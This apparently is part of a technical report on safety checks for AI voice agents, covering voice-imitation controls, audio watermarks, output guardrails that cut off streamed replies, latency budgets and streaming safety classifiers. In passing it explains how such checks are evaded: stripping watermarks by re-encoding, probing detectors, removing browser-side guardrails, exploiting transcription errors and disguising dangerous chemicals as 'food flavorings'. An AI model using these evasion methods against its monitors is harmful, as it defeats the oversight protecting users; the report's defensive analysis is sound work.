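Some products have no single permitted voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the voice of its live translation model may shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The second problem suggests that the voice is supposed to change with the speaker. A check would then have to identify the speaker before it could determine which voice was correct.

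Amazon designed its speech-to-speech model, Nova Sonic, to adapt its tone and style to the user's. A voice check on such a model has to allow softer or livelier speech but block a switch to another person's voice.

### Imitation in GPT-Live

By 2026 the models themselves seem to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how testers tried to provoke failures with every system-level safeguard switched off, so that no separate classifier could mask the model's behavior. OpenAI found the model "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, apparently in an early round, and then focused on areas such as sexual content and self-harm. This suggests that GPT-Live seldom imitates people even without those safeguards.

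OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) mentions nine voices in ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating a real person. OpenAI does not specify the safeguards or say whether a classifier like GPT-4o's still runs. It also gives no number of attempts or failures, so the announcement is weaker evidence than the 2024 figures in that respect.

### Checking permission before the call

Businesses often want a voice of their own, which a fixed list cannot provide. OpenAI offers two ways to create one for GPT-Live, and the first, open to any API customer, is to describe the voice in words. Customers may not ask for a named person, a fictional character or a child, but they do not have to supply proof of consent. A description that leaves out the name could still produce a voice close to a well-known one.

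Copying a recorded voice requires approval, and OpenAI offers it only to eligible customers. They must submit two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed consent sentence, and the service rejects the recording if the wording differs from the script. The second is the sample for the model to copy and must contain at least five seconds of actual speech. The service also rejects the recordings if they come from different people.

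This is also speaker comparison, but without a latency budget. No caller is waiting, so the software can collect five seconds of speech, for which the error rate in the table above is 1.4% rather than 16.4%. The fixed sentence also makes it harder to use old recordings of a celebrity, but it would not necessarily stop someone who had already cloned the voice with another tool and made the clone read the sentence.

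Microsoft also requires a recorded statement before it will build a personal voice, in which the speaker gives their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. Google offers a fixed list of voices, with 30 in Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. These measures limit which voices a customer can select, but detecting when a model departs from the selected voice during a call still requires checking the output.

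### Watermarks and what they can prove afterwards

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and its API. The watermark is a pattern in the sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. Google DeepMind adds SynthID to all audio from its own models.

A watermark supports enforcement after the fact by helping to establish that a recording came from an AI system, but it cannot keep a model from using the wrong voice. OpenAI's verification service checks an uploaded file, so a person who receives a suspicious call must record it first. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, because people can sometimes strip one out. The audio may also come from a system that never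 added one.

Ordinary processing can remove a watermark too. *Moshi* (2024) tested an existing watermarking method, AudioSeal, on ten-second clips of the model's speech. The average detection score was 0.9999 on unprocessed watermarked clips. After the researchers compressed and decompressed the clips with Moshi's audio encoder, the score fell to 0.08, about the same as for clips without a watermark. The encoder discards information that isn't needed to reproduce the speech, including the watermark.

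The same researchers then tried to add the mark during generation by nudging the model's choice of tokens. This failed because converting the sound back into tokens often gives different ones. About 77% of the tokens in the first of the eight streams were unchanged after conversion to sound and back, but only 30% of those in the last. Two later methods have made progress on Moshi. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports high detection rates with very few false alarms, and *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* marks only the first four streams.

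A forger can also use a public detector to test whether a watermark is gone. According to a notice in Speechify's API documentation, the company offers a free checking service because a California law requires one. The service answers only yes or no, since a confidence score would show a forger whether each change to the audio was helping. With an openly published model, a forger may not need to alter the audio at all. The Moshi paper points out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling one line of code.

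## Turn-based voice agents: cutting off a reply that has begun

Checking what a reply means requires more of the reply than checking whose voice it is in, but a turn-based system can supply the text early. For example, developers use OpenAI's Realtime API to build voice agents on turn-based speech-to-speech models, which generate a reply several times faster than it plays. A check can therefore run on words several seconds before the user hears them. The opening of the reply is harder to check in time because it starts playing almost as soon as it is generated.

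### A transcript that runs ahead of the sound

After the user finishes speaking, a Realtime model sends back a stream of audio and a stream of text. The text is a transcript of the reply and arrives about a word at a time. Microsoft's *Use the GPT Realtime API for speech and audio*, a guide for developers who use the same models through Microsoft's cloud, includes the log of a small test program, and readers can work out the streams' speeds from it.

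The model's reply in the log is "Sure, I'm here to help. What do you need assistance with?" Its audio is 172,800 bytes, which at 48,000 bytes a second is 3.6 seconds of speech, or about 16 characters a second. The program also prints a line roughly every 100 ms while it waits, so the timing of the reply can be estimated from the log. The first words of text arrived about 0.2 seconds before the first sound, and the last word about 0.3 seconds after the first sound. All the audio had arrived by about 0.6 seconds after the first sound.

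The text therefore came at about 110 characters a second, seven times the speed of the speech. By the time the transcript was complete, a listener would have heard less than a tenth of the reply. One greeting is a tiny sample, but Microsoft also states in its API reference that the server produces audio faster than real time. OpenAI allows for the difference too, in the timer that an agent can use to prompt a caller who has gone quiet. The timer starts when the reply has finished playing, which may be long after the model finished generating it.

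The lead depends on the conversation having turns. The model has the whole request before it starts, and it can finish its answer without waiting for the user's reaction. A full-duplex model such as GPT-Live has to keep adjusting to a user who may speak at any moment, so it can't get as far ahead.

### Guardrails in the Agents SDK

OpenAI released the TypeScript version of its Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, on June 3, 2025, according to the conference organizer AI Engineer. For voice agents, the library includes output guardrails, which are checks that the developer writes and the library runs on the transcript of the reply. By default, they run each time the transcript has grown by 100 characters and again when it is complete, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. They run in parallel, so they add nothing to time to first audio. A developer can lengthen the interval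 or run the checks only at the end.

A guardrail can call another AI model or simply search for a word. OpenAI's example stops the agent from mentioning someone called Dom by running a case-sensitive search for "Dom". The same search would also stop an airline's agent that began a sentence with "Domestic flights". How well a more capable classifier can judge an unfinished answer is a separate question.

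When a guardrail trips, the library notifies the application, cancels the rest of the reply and clears the audio waiting to play. It then sends the model an explanation of which rule it broke, so that the model can speak a corrected reply. The developer can write this explanation, called a policy hint. Without one, the library sends the guardrail's name, according to OpenAI's documentation for the code. In the example the name is "No mention of Dom", so the model receives the forbidden word again just before its next attempt.

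Cancelling a reply does little unless the queued audio is also discarded. In Microsoft's log, the model had finished generating the reply 0.6 seconds after the first sound, when a listener would still have had three seconds of speech left to hear. With WebRTC, a standard for live audio in web browsers, OpenAI's server holds the queue and can empty it. With a WebSocket, a general-purpose data connection that operators often use between servers, the audio has already left OpenAI, so the developer's own code has to stop playback. If that code is missing, the guardrail will trip and the log will record a successful intervention, but the caller will still hear the entire unsafe reply.

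Stopping the speech also does not undo the agent's actions. If the guardrail cuts off "I've refunded your order", the customer still has the refund. The SDK has a separate control that pauses a tool call until the application or a person approves it.

If the SDK session runs in a user's browser, a technically skilled user can probably alter the code and remove the guardrail. This hardly matters when the guardrail protects customers from an agent's mistakes, but it matters a great deal when the user is trying to get forbidden material. The operator can instead attach its own server to the same call through a second connection and monitor the transcript from there. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes this setup for the Realtime API as well.

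### How much unsafe speech the listener hears

Four times determine how much unsafe speech reaches the listener:

exposed speech = max(0, *d* + *c* + *s* − *L*)

Here *d* is the detection time, from when the model generates the first unsafe word until the system has enough text to start a check that can recognize the problem. The check takes *c* seconds, and stopping the sound takes *s*. *L* is the lead at the first unsafe word, the time between the model generating that word and the listener hearing it. If *L* is greater than *d* + *c* + *s*, the listener hears none of the unsafe speech. The calculation for a broadcast-style buffer had the same form, with the length of the buffer in place of *L*.

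Suppose the model writes 200 characters a second, the voice speaks 15 characters a second, and playback starts 0.3 seconds after the first character is written. The check runs once 100 characters are written and takes 0.3 seconds, and stopping is instant. If the reply is unsafe from its first word, the text is only 0.3 seconds ahead of the speech at that word. Collecting 100 characters takes 0.5 seconds and checking them takes 0.3 seconds, so the system cuts off the reply at 0.8 seconds. By then the listener has heard 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 seconds of speech, which is seven or eight characters.

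If the check takes one second, the cutoff comes at 1.5 seconds and the listener has heard 1.2 seconds of the reply, or about three words. The table varies the other assumptions, but the reply is always unsafe from the start.

| Text speed (characters/s) | Check runs after | Check takes | Cutoff | Speech heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 characters | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 0.5 s (8 characters) |
| 200 | 100 characters | 1 s | 1.5 s | 1.2 s (18 characters) |
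| 100 | 100 characters | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 1.0 s (15 characters) |
| 200 | 500 characters | 0.3 s | 2.8 s | 2.5 s (38 characters) |
| 200 | whole reply of 1,000 characters | 0.3 s | 5.3 s | 5.0 s (75 characters) |
| 15 (speaking pace) | 100 characters | 0.3 s | 7.0 s | 6.7 s (100 characters) |

The row for 100 characters a second is closest to Microsoft's log. Stopping the reply also adds latency, which Microsoft says is typically about 100 ms for WebRTC and 200 ms for a WebSocket, so a realistic figure for that row is 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. In the last row, the text arrives no faster than the speech, so the listener hears all 100 characters before the check can return a result.

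Unsafe words later in the reply are much easier to catch. In the original example, the model generates the 150th character at 0.75 seconds, but the listener would not hear it until 10.3 seconds. The next check starts at 200 characters and finishes at 1.3 seconds, nine seconds before the listener would hear the 150th character. Even a check that took several seconds would finish in time. OpenAI claims only that the guardrail "often" cuts off unsafe output before the user hears it, and given these timings, nearly all the exceptions should be in the first few words.

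Those few words can still do harm. Half a second is long enough to say "yes", and a user who has asked whether two medicines are safe together may act on that word alone. An operator could prevent this by withholding playback until the first check has passed, which in the original example would delay the reply by half a second. After that, the lead protects the rest of the reply without adding further delay. Alternatively, the agent could play a stock phrase while the first check runs. GPT-Realtime-2, a model that OpenAI released in May 2026, can begin with words such as "let me check that", which OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) calls preambles.

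Short replies need separate treatment because many never reach 100 characters. The greeting in Microsoft's log has 57 characters, so the SDK would check it only once, when the transcript was complete. If that check took 0.3 seconds, the listener would have heard at most about a second of the greeting by then.

Waiting for the complete reply lets the check judge the answer as a whole. In the table, the user hears five seconds of a 67-second reply before this check can stop it. More frequent checks reduce that exposure but require more computation. A 1,000-character reply triggers about ten checks, and if each one rereads the reply from the beginning, the classifier processes at least 5,500 characters in total. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

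### Withholding the reply until the request passes

LiteLLM, a program that relays messages between an application and a model provider, instead checks what the user said before the model starts to answer. According to LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*, the program turns off the API's automatic replies when the call begins. OpenAI's server still detects the end of each turn and transcribes it. LiteLLM then compares the transcript with its rules and tells the model to respond only if nothing matches.

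When this blocking check catches a request, the user hears no unsafe speech, but the check delays every turn. According to Microsoft, transcription starts only after the server has closed the user's turn, so it can't overlap with turn detection as it does in many cascades. If transcription took 300 ms and a keyword search took almost no time, a service that normally needs about 700 ms to first audio would need about 1 second. Replacing the keyword search with a 300 ms classifier would raise that to about 1.3 seconds. Developers can build the same check without LiteLLM, and OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* recommends it to those comfortable with "a bit more latency" in exchange for control over inputs.

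Running the check while the model prepares its reply, as in the cascade example, would save most of that time. This is safe if the model can only talk, but an agent that can issue refunds might act on a malicious request before the check finishes. OpenAI similarly recommends, for agents in general, a blocking check when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and a parallel one when speed matters more.

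The request check depends on an accurate transcript. A Realtime model works directly from the user's audio, while a separate speech recognition model produces the transcript, which OpenAI warns developers to treat as "a rough guide". Someone could look for a pronunciation that the recognizer transcribes incorrectly but the Realtime model interprets correctly. The check can also block harmless requests. One of LiteLLM's sample rules blocks the phrase "system update" as an attempt to override the agent's instructions, so it would also block a customer who says their phone failed to install a system update.

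When a rule matches, LiteLLM cancels any reply in progress and has the model read out a warning. LiteLLM's claim that the model never processes the forbidden instruction may be too strong. By the time the transcript exists, OpenAI's server has already added the user's audio to the conversation, and the steps LiteLLM lists do not include deleting it. If the audio stays there, the model could still act on it after the user's next turn, even a harmless one like "go on" that would pass the check.

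The check can also be missing altogether, because only LiteLLM's own content filter currently supports this mode. If an operator selects another company's filter, LiteLLM logs an error but still starts, and it runs every call without the check. An operator who doesn't read the start-up log may not find out, so it is sensible to place a test call containing a blocked phrase after every change to the settings.

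### Recording what the user heard

Users also cut off replies by talking over them, which is called barge-in. Barge-in is harder to handle correctly because text generation runs ahead of playback. At the speeds in the worked example, a 600-character reply is fully generated after three seconds but takes 40 seconds to play. If the user interrupts five seconds into playback, they have heard only 75 characters, while the model's record contains all 600.

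The system therefore has to truncate the reply, which means removing the unplayed part from the conversation. With WebRTC or an ordinary phone connection, OpenAI's server controls the playback queue and truncates automatically. With a WebSocket, the server cancels the reply and reports that the user has started speaking. The developer's software then stops playback, works out how much of the reply has played, and sends that figure (for example, 1,500 ms) to the server.

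Mistakes in the record of a call can mislead both the model and any later check. The Pipecat caller, for example, appeared to accept terms he never heard. A model using that record would treat the deal as agreed, and a check that searched it for the terms would find them and pass the call.

Truncation corrects the model's memory but leaves the written record incomplete. OpenAI explains that the model can't align its transcript precisely with its audio, so the server can't supply a transcript that ends where the audio did. According to Microsoft's reference, the server deletes the text so that the conversation contains nothing the user doesn't know about. The SDK likewise keeps no final transcript of an interrupted reply, and by default it doesn't store the audio either. An operator who relies on the standard history may therefore have no text for interrupted replies, which are often the ones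 a reviewer wants to see.

The operator can avoid this by saving the transcript as it arrives, along with the point where playback stopped. At 15 characters a second, 1,500 ms of playback covers roughly the first 22 characters. If there is a dispute about what an agent promised, the operator could run speech recognition on the audio that played. Keeping the unheard text in a separate record is also useful, because the operator needs to know if the model wrote something dangerous, even if the user interrupted before hearing it.

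Barge-in can also leave a check running on the interrupted reply. If the result arrives two seconds later, the agent may already be giving a new, harmless answer. The SDK attaches the offending message's ID to each alarm, and an application that controls its own playback should compare that ID with the current reply's ID before stopping playback.

### What to play after a cutoff

A cutoff can make a reply more dangerous. If the reply is "You can mix those two medicines as long as you wait six hours" and the sound stops after two seconds, the user hears only "You can mix those two medicines". With a long lead, the system could let the current sentence finish, provided it was safe, and discard the next one. Because the transcript and audio don't line up exactly, the software would need to find the end of the sentence another way, perhaps by looking for a pause in the queued audio.

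Silence is the simplest thing to play after cutting off a reply, and probably the worst. Users cannot tell why the sound stopped, and may repeat themselves or assume that the line has dropped. Even developers with access to the logs couldn't tell whether a safety measure or a bug was responsible when Realtime replies began losing their last words. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Audio is randomly cutting off at the end*, one developer blamed the content filter and estimated that it wrongly cut off 5 to 10% of messages, but added that the fault also seemed to occur at random. Another doubted this explanation because a filter should have produced an error message, and none had appeared. The transcripts were complete even when the audio was not.

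A spoken refusal at least tells the user that the agent is still there. If the operator has written and recorded it in advance, it needs no check and can play at once. But the more it explains, the more it helps someone trying to get around the filter. LiteLLM's warning includes the phrase that triggered it and the reason for the rule, which helps an honest customer rephrase the question but also shows an attacker which words to avoid. Even a vague refusal reveals that a filter has fired, and its timing hints at which part of the answer triggered it. Pretending that a fault has occurred is not much better. GPT-Realtime-2 can say "I'm having trouble with that right now" when something goes wrong, but a user who hears this after a safety cutoff will reasonably try again.

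A corrected continuation, the SDK's approach, suits ordinary mistakes. If the agent has begun to quote the wrong price, "Sorry, let me correct that" retracts what the customer heard, which neither silence nor a refusal does. It takes longer, because the model has to generate a new reply, which can also be wrong. When the user is deliberately seeking something harmful, a fixed refusal is safer, because a corrected continuation gives the model that just produced an unsafe answer another attempt at the same request.

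The choice matters most for a user in distress. If someone mentions suicide, the agent's reply may well trigger a self-harm filter, and falling silent or hanging up would then leave them without support at the worst moment. It would be better to play a short prepared message that acknowledges what the person said and gives a crisis line, keep the call open, and transfer it to a human if the operator has one.

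This comparison rests mostly on reasoning, because the studies of conversational delay described earlier tested pauses and fillers, not what people do when a voice stops mid-sentence. The choice should also depend on the number of false alarms, since a mistaken hang-up ends the call and a mistaken correction takes only a few seconds. When real faults are rare, most cutoffs will be mistakes, judging by the figures for GPT-4o's voice classifier.

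### When OpenAI ends the session itself

OpenAI also runs its own checks on Realtime calls, whatever checks the developer has installed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) states that the company uses "active classifiers" on sessions and can halt conversations that violate its rules on harmful content. The company published this statement on August 28, 2025, when it made the API generally available, and repeated it word for word when it released GPT-Realtime-2 on May 7, 2026.

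Neither announcement states whether the classifiers read the transcript or listen to the audio, how quickly they act, how many sessions they end or what the user hears when they do. They seem more likely to use the transcript to judge content, since OpenAI's moderation model for developers accepts text and images but not audio. Without knowing the classifiers' speed, nobody outside the company can apply the exposed-speech formula to them. The technology site The Decoder commented on the 2025 release that, given the history of language model security, halting sessions should not be the only safeguard. OpenAI also points developers to the guardrails in the Agents SDK.

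OpenAI has a less drastic measure for its text models that could be useful in voice. If a user may be violating its policies, the company can delay the start of a reply while it runs additional checks, according to its *Safety checks*. It suggests that developers show a loading spinner in the meantime. A voice agent would need a spoken filler instead, but the approach would suit a tight latency budget because only users who have already raised suspicion would wait for a blocking check.

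Developers can help OpenAI identify those users by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every Realtime session. If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it can then block that person without blocking the developer's other customers. Identifiers do not carry over between sessions, so the developer has to send the code again with each call. OpenAI currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a false alarm at this stage is far more serious than one that interrupts a sentence.

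## Classifiers that judge an unfinished answer

A guardrail that runs after the first 100 characters can stop a dangerous reply only if its classifier can recognize the danger from those characters. Developers usually train safety classifiers on complete answers, which already contain any harmful part, but an unfinished answer may not contain it yet. For example, harmless and harmful answers can both open with "Sure, here are the steps." A classifier that blocks the reply at that point will cut off many harmless answers, while one that waits for the steps may let the listener hear some harmful ones.

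### Token, sentence or whole answer

*FreoStream* (2026) formally defines a streaming classifier, which judges text while a language model is still writing it. After the model writes token *t*, the classifier takes only the user's request and the tokens up to *t*, and returns a judgment (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block).

An operator can also run the classifier less often. Judging every token gives the earliest warning, but a 160-token answer then needs 160 judgments, many on fragments that stop mid-phrase. Judging the whole answer takes one call and uses the full text, but it has to wait until the model has finished writing. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the answer is judged at the end of each sentence.

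Tests by Yu and colleagues show how badly a whole-answer classifier can do on partial text. Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, has one version for complete answers and another for streaming. On complete answers from one test set, the whole-answer version had an F1 score of 95.3% (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100% is perfect). When Yu and colleagues revealed the same answers a piece at a time, it wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless ones at some point. These answers were unusually long and hard to judge because they included the model's written reasoning. On four other test sets, it wrongly flagged between 5% and 20% of harmless answers. Part of the problem is that a harmless answer in 16 pieces gives the classifier 16 chances to raise a false alarm.

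### SentGuard's training on partial answers

SentGuard is a classifier built on a language model with 4 billion parameters. To train it, Yu and colleagues made a dataset called StreamSafe, which has about 62,000 examples, about 53,000 of them with unfinished answers. They cut the answers at punctuation marks, including commas, so a "sentence" is often only a clause and averages about ten tokens. Their software makes no exception for decimals, so it would split "take 2.5 milligrams" after "2.", which could matter for an agent that reads out doses.

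The first sentence that contains unsafe material is marked in each unsafe answer. Versions that stop before that sentence are labeled safe, while those that end with it or with one of the next two pieces are labeled unsafe. The classifier therefore trains mostly on examples near the point where an answer becomes unsafe. The researchers also kept one early fragment and the full text of each safe answer, so that the classifier learns that an unfinished answer can be harmless.

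Adding partial answers to the training data raised the share of unsafe answers that SentGuard caught within the first two pieces from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public test set. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. The larger streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught about 70% and wrongly flagged 9.3%. One of the five sets was StreamSafe's own test portion, which favours SentGuard.

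The 90.5% figure is based on counting pieces from the start of the answer rather than from the start of the harm. An alarm at the second clause is a successful prediction if the harm begins in the fourth, but if the harm began in the first, the user has already received an unsafe clause. Both cases count the same in the score, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how much unsafe speech will reach users.

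### From total time to the first sound

The language model writes each clause into a buffer, and the user receives it only after SentGuard has approved the answer up to that point. While SentGuard checks, the model writes the next clause. Yu and colleagues compare this arrangement with two others, using a formula for the total time each needs to deliver an answer that passes every check. Let *N* be the number of tokens, *M* the number of pieces, *v* the model's speed in tokens per second and *D* the time one check takes.

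- Check once at the end: *T* = *N*/*v* + *D*
- Check each piece before writing the next: *T* = *N*/*v* + *MD*
- Check each piece while writing the next: *T* = *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*, where Δ = max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*)

Δ is the time a check keeps running after the model has written the next piece. If the check finishes first, Δ is zero and only the last check adds time, because the model has nothing left to write while that check runs.

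The average answer in their tests had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 ms. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the model needs 3.2 seconds to write the answer and 200 ms to write each piece. A 36 ms check fits into those 200 ms, so Δ is zero. A listener mainly notices time to first audio rather than total time, and time to first audio depends on when the first approved text reaches the speech synthesizer. The last column gives that time, counted from when the model starts writing.

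| Arrangement | Total time | First piece ready for synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.200 s | 0.200 s |
| One check at the end | 3.236 s | 3.236 s |
| Check each piece, then write the next | 3.776 s | 0.236 s |
| Check each piece while writing the next | 3.236 s | 0.236 s |

A single check at the end takes the same total time as SentGuard's buffer, but if playback has to wait for approval, the single check leaves the caller in silence for three seconds longer. Stopping to check every piece adds 576 ms in total, yet the first piece is ready just as early as with SentGuard's buffer. The listener would never hear the rest of that delay, because a ten-token piece is about seven or eight words and takes three seconds to say, long enough for even the stop-and-check arrangement to approve another dozen pieces. Running the check alongside generation is SentGuard's main advantage for readers,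 but it therefore gains almost nothing in a spoken reply of this kind.

The delay from the first check depends on the synthesizer. If the synthesizer needs a whole clause before it can start, the check adds only 36 ms. A synthesizer that could have started on the first token also has to wait about 180 ms for the next nine tokens. The combined 216 ms would raise the total in Twilio's budget from 1,115 to about 1,330 ms and put the platform's share at its 1,100 ms limit. Most of the 216 ms is spent collecting enough text to judge, so a faster classifier would hardly reduce it.

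### What to teach a classifier about a harmless opening

Researchers disagree about how to label a training example that contains only the start of a harmful answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, they gave every partial answer the label of the complete one, so if an answer ends with instructions for making a chemical weapon, even its first word is labeled harmful. After each token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer when that estimate passes a threshold.

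*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, explains the drawback using two hypothetical answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Trained on both labels, the classifier gives the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though it contains nothing wrong. The two kinds of answer may be equally common in the training data, but in real use nearly all answers with that opening would be harmless.

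Their remedy weights each position in training in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the classifier's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, so positions with low scores hardly count. The classifier can then rate the shared opening as harmless without penalty, provided it gives a high score once the harm appears. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer carries a heavy penalty, which suits streaming because one false alarm ends the answer. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. Sixteen tokens take about 0.3 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second, but nearly five seconds to speak. The method is therefore much better suited to a system that generates text ahead of speech.

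Qwen3Guard's streaming version learns to find the boundary where an answer becomes unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers located this boundary automatically by cutting an unsafe answer after each token, having several language models continue it, and judging the results with the whole-answer classifier. A token could mark the boundary only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe in itself. The developers added the second condition because some language models will continue almost anything in a harmful way. Everything before the boundary counts as safe and everything after it as unsafe.

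This classifier raises an alarm only after it labels two tokens in a row unsafe. In about 86% of 813 unsafe answers, the first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Its F1 scores were about two points lower on average than those of the version that reads complete answers.

### StreamGuard: predicting where an answer is going

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a classifier that predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be instead of using a boundary. Given the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", a boundary classifier may still return "safe" because no instructions have appeared. StreamGuard should already return a high score because most ways of finishing the sentence are dangerous.

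To create the training signal, the researchers took a partial answer and had four language models write four continuations each. A Qwen3Guard model then scored each of the 16 completed answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The training target is the average:

target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

If 12 of 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original answer later became harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless. This avoids the problem that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but the target depends on which models write the continuations. Models that usually refuse dangerous requests would give a risky opening too low a target. Mistakes by the classifier that scores the continuations can also carry over to StreamGuard.

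Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the same 813 unsafe answers. They counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began. The last column gives false alarms on a separate set of harmless answers chosen because they resemble harmful ones. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
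| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of continuations | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, best continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Prediction reduced the number of missed answers from about 64 to 40, with almost no change in false alarms. The gain was useful but modest, and it was less clear for smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard missed fewer answers than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard (4.8% against 6.3%) but raised more false alarms (6.0% against 4.9%).

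In 91% of the test answers, the harm began in the first sentence, and an alarm counted as on time even if it came at that sentence's last word. If the system plays audio as soon as it is ready, the listener may hear some of the harmful sentence before an on-time alarm. The system can prevent this by holding back the whole sentence until the check has finished.

### Early alarms and false alarms

The last two rows of the table show the trade-off between early and accurate decisions. In one variant, the researchers set the training target to the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, so an opening counts as dangerous if even one likely ending is dangerous. This variant gave the most timely alarms but wrongly flagged 50% more harmless answers. In the other variant, they used the best continuation, so an opening counts as dangerous only if every likely ending is dangerous. False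 alarms fell slightly, but late alarms more than tripled.

General-purpose models have the same trade-off. Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge partial answers without training it for the task. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, it caught 94% of unsafe answers within two pieces but wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones. SentGuard, a far smaller model, caught 98% and wrongly flagged 15%.

In speech, the trade-off matters most at the start of the reply, before the text is far ahead of the voice. There, the operator can make false alarms less disruptive by having an early alarm only hold the audio until another clause is ready, so that a mistake delays the reply by about a quarter of a second. SentGuard's "uncertain" label would suit this, although in its published streaming results that label counts as a reason to block.

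Anthropic's newer system uses early warnings in a similar way. A classifier that uses very little compute monitors every answer and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a slower, more accurate one. Frequent false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because they don't stop an answer by themselves.

### Compute costs and false refusals

Sharma and colleagues report that the first Anthropic system increased the computation needed to serve the model by 23.7% and raised the share of refused requests on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 paper compares four designs, starting with an updated version of that system. Testers tried to get around each design, and the last column counts attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

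| Design | Compute (first row = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if suspicious | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier if suspicious | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

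Having the classifier read the reply together with the request roughly halved the rate of serious breaches. Attackers had, for example, told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that read only the reply. A voice system is open to the same trick, so its reply classifier should also receive the transcript of the user's request, even though it may contain errors.

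The probe in the last row needs the least computation. It applies a simple formula to numbers that the language model has already computed while writing, so nothing has to read the text a second time. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. However, using a probe requires access to the inside of the model, so a business that rents a voice model through an API would depend on the provider to run it.

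The refusal rates in this table are not comparable with the false-alarm rates of SentGuard and StreamGuard. Anthropic measured ordinary traffic with a classifier that detects only help with a few kinds of weapon, while SentGuard and StreamGuard cover many kinds of harm and were tested on sets full of sensitive questions. The gap is still large enough to matter when planning a product. If each reply had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, 79% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with 1% if the chance were 0.05%. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own calls before letting a streaming classifier stop them.

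### How a check can finish in 60 milliseconds

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking checks that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. One check reads the user's request before the agent starts, and another reads the agent's final response. They look for attacks and, optionally, for requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice.

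The classifier writes only one token, "allow" or "block". Language models write one token at a time but can process the tokens of a prompt together, so leaving out an explanation saves most of the usual wait. Nearly all the remaining time is spent reading the prompt. About 93% of the prompt is instructions that are the same for every request, and the server stores the results of processing them. With a 1,000-token prompt, it would process only about 70 new tokens per request.

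Uber's classifier has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Each check therefore needs roughly as much computation as a small model would, while the classifier keeps much of the ability of a larger one. Uber runs it on its own servers because calls to outside providers could not consistently meet its 100 ms target.

Pal and colleagues measured the checks at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second on one processor. Half finished within 19 to 25 ms, and 90% within 57 to 61 ms. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms as the load increased. A call with 20 replies and two checks per reply has 40 checks, so about one such call in three would include a check slower than the 99th percentile, though a delay of around a tenth of a second is still tolerable.

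Two 60 ms checks would fit within both of Twilio's limits, whereas two 200 ms checks would not. But Uber's figures leave out network and application time, which a voice operator would have to add. The response check also waits for the complete response, which takes 3.2 seconds to generate in the SentGuard example. To avoid a long silence, the operator would have to run the check on the first clause, but Pal and colleagues did not test it on partial answers. The system also does not process prompts above a fixed length, which make up 2.1% of Uber's traffic. A long phone call could reach that limit, and the operator would have to decide whether to fail open, fail closed or check only the most recent part of the conversation.

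### What smaller models get wrong

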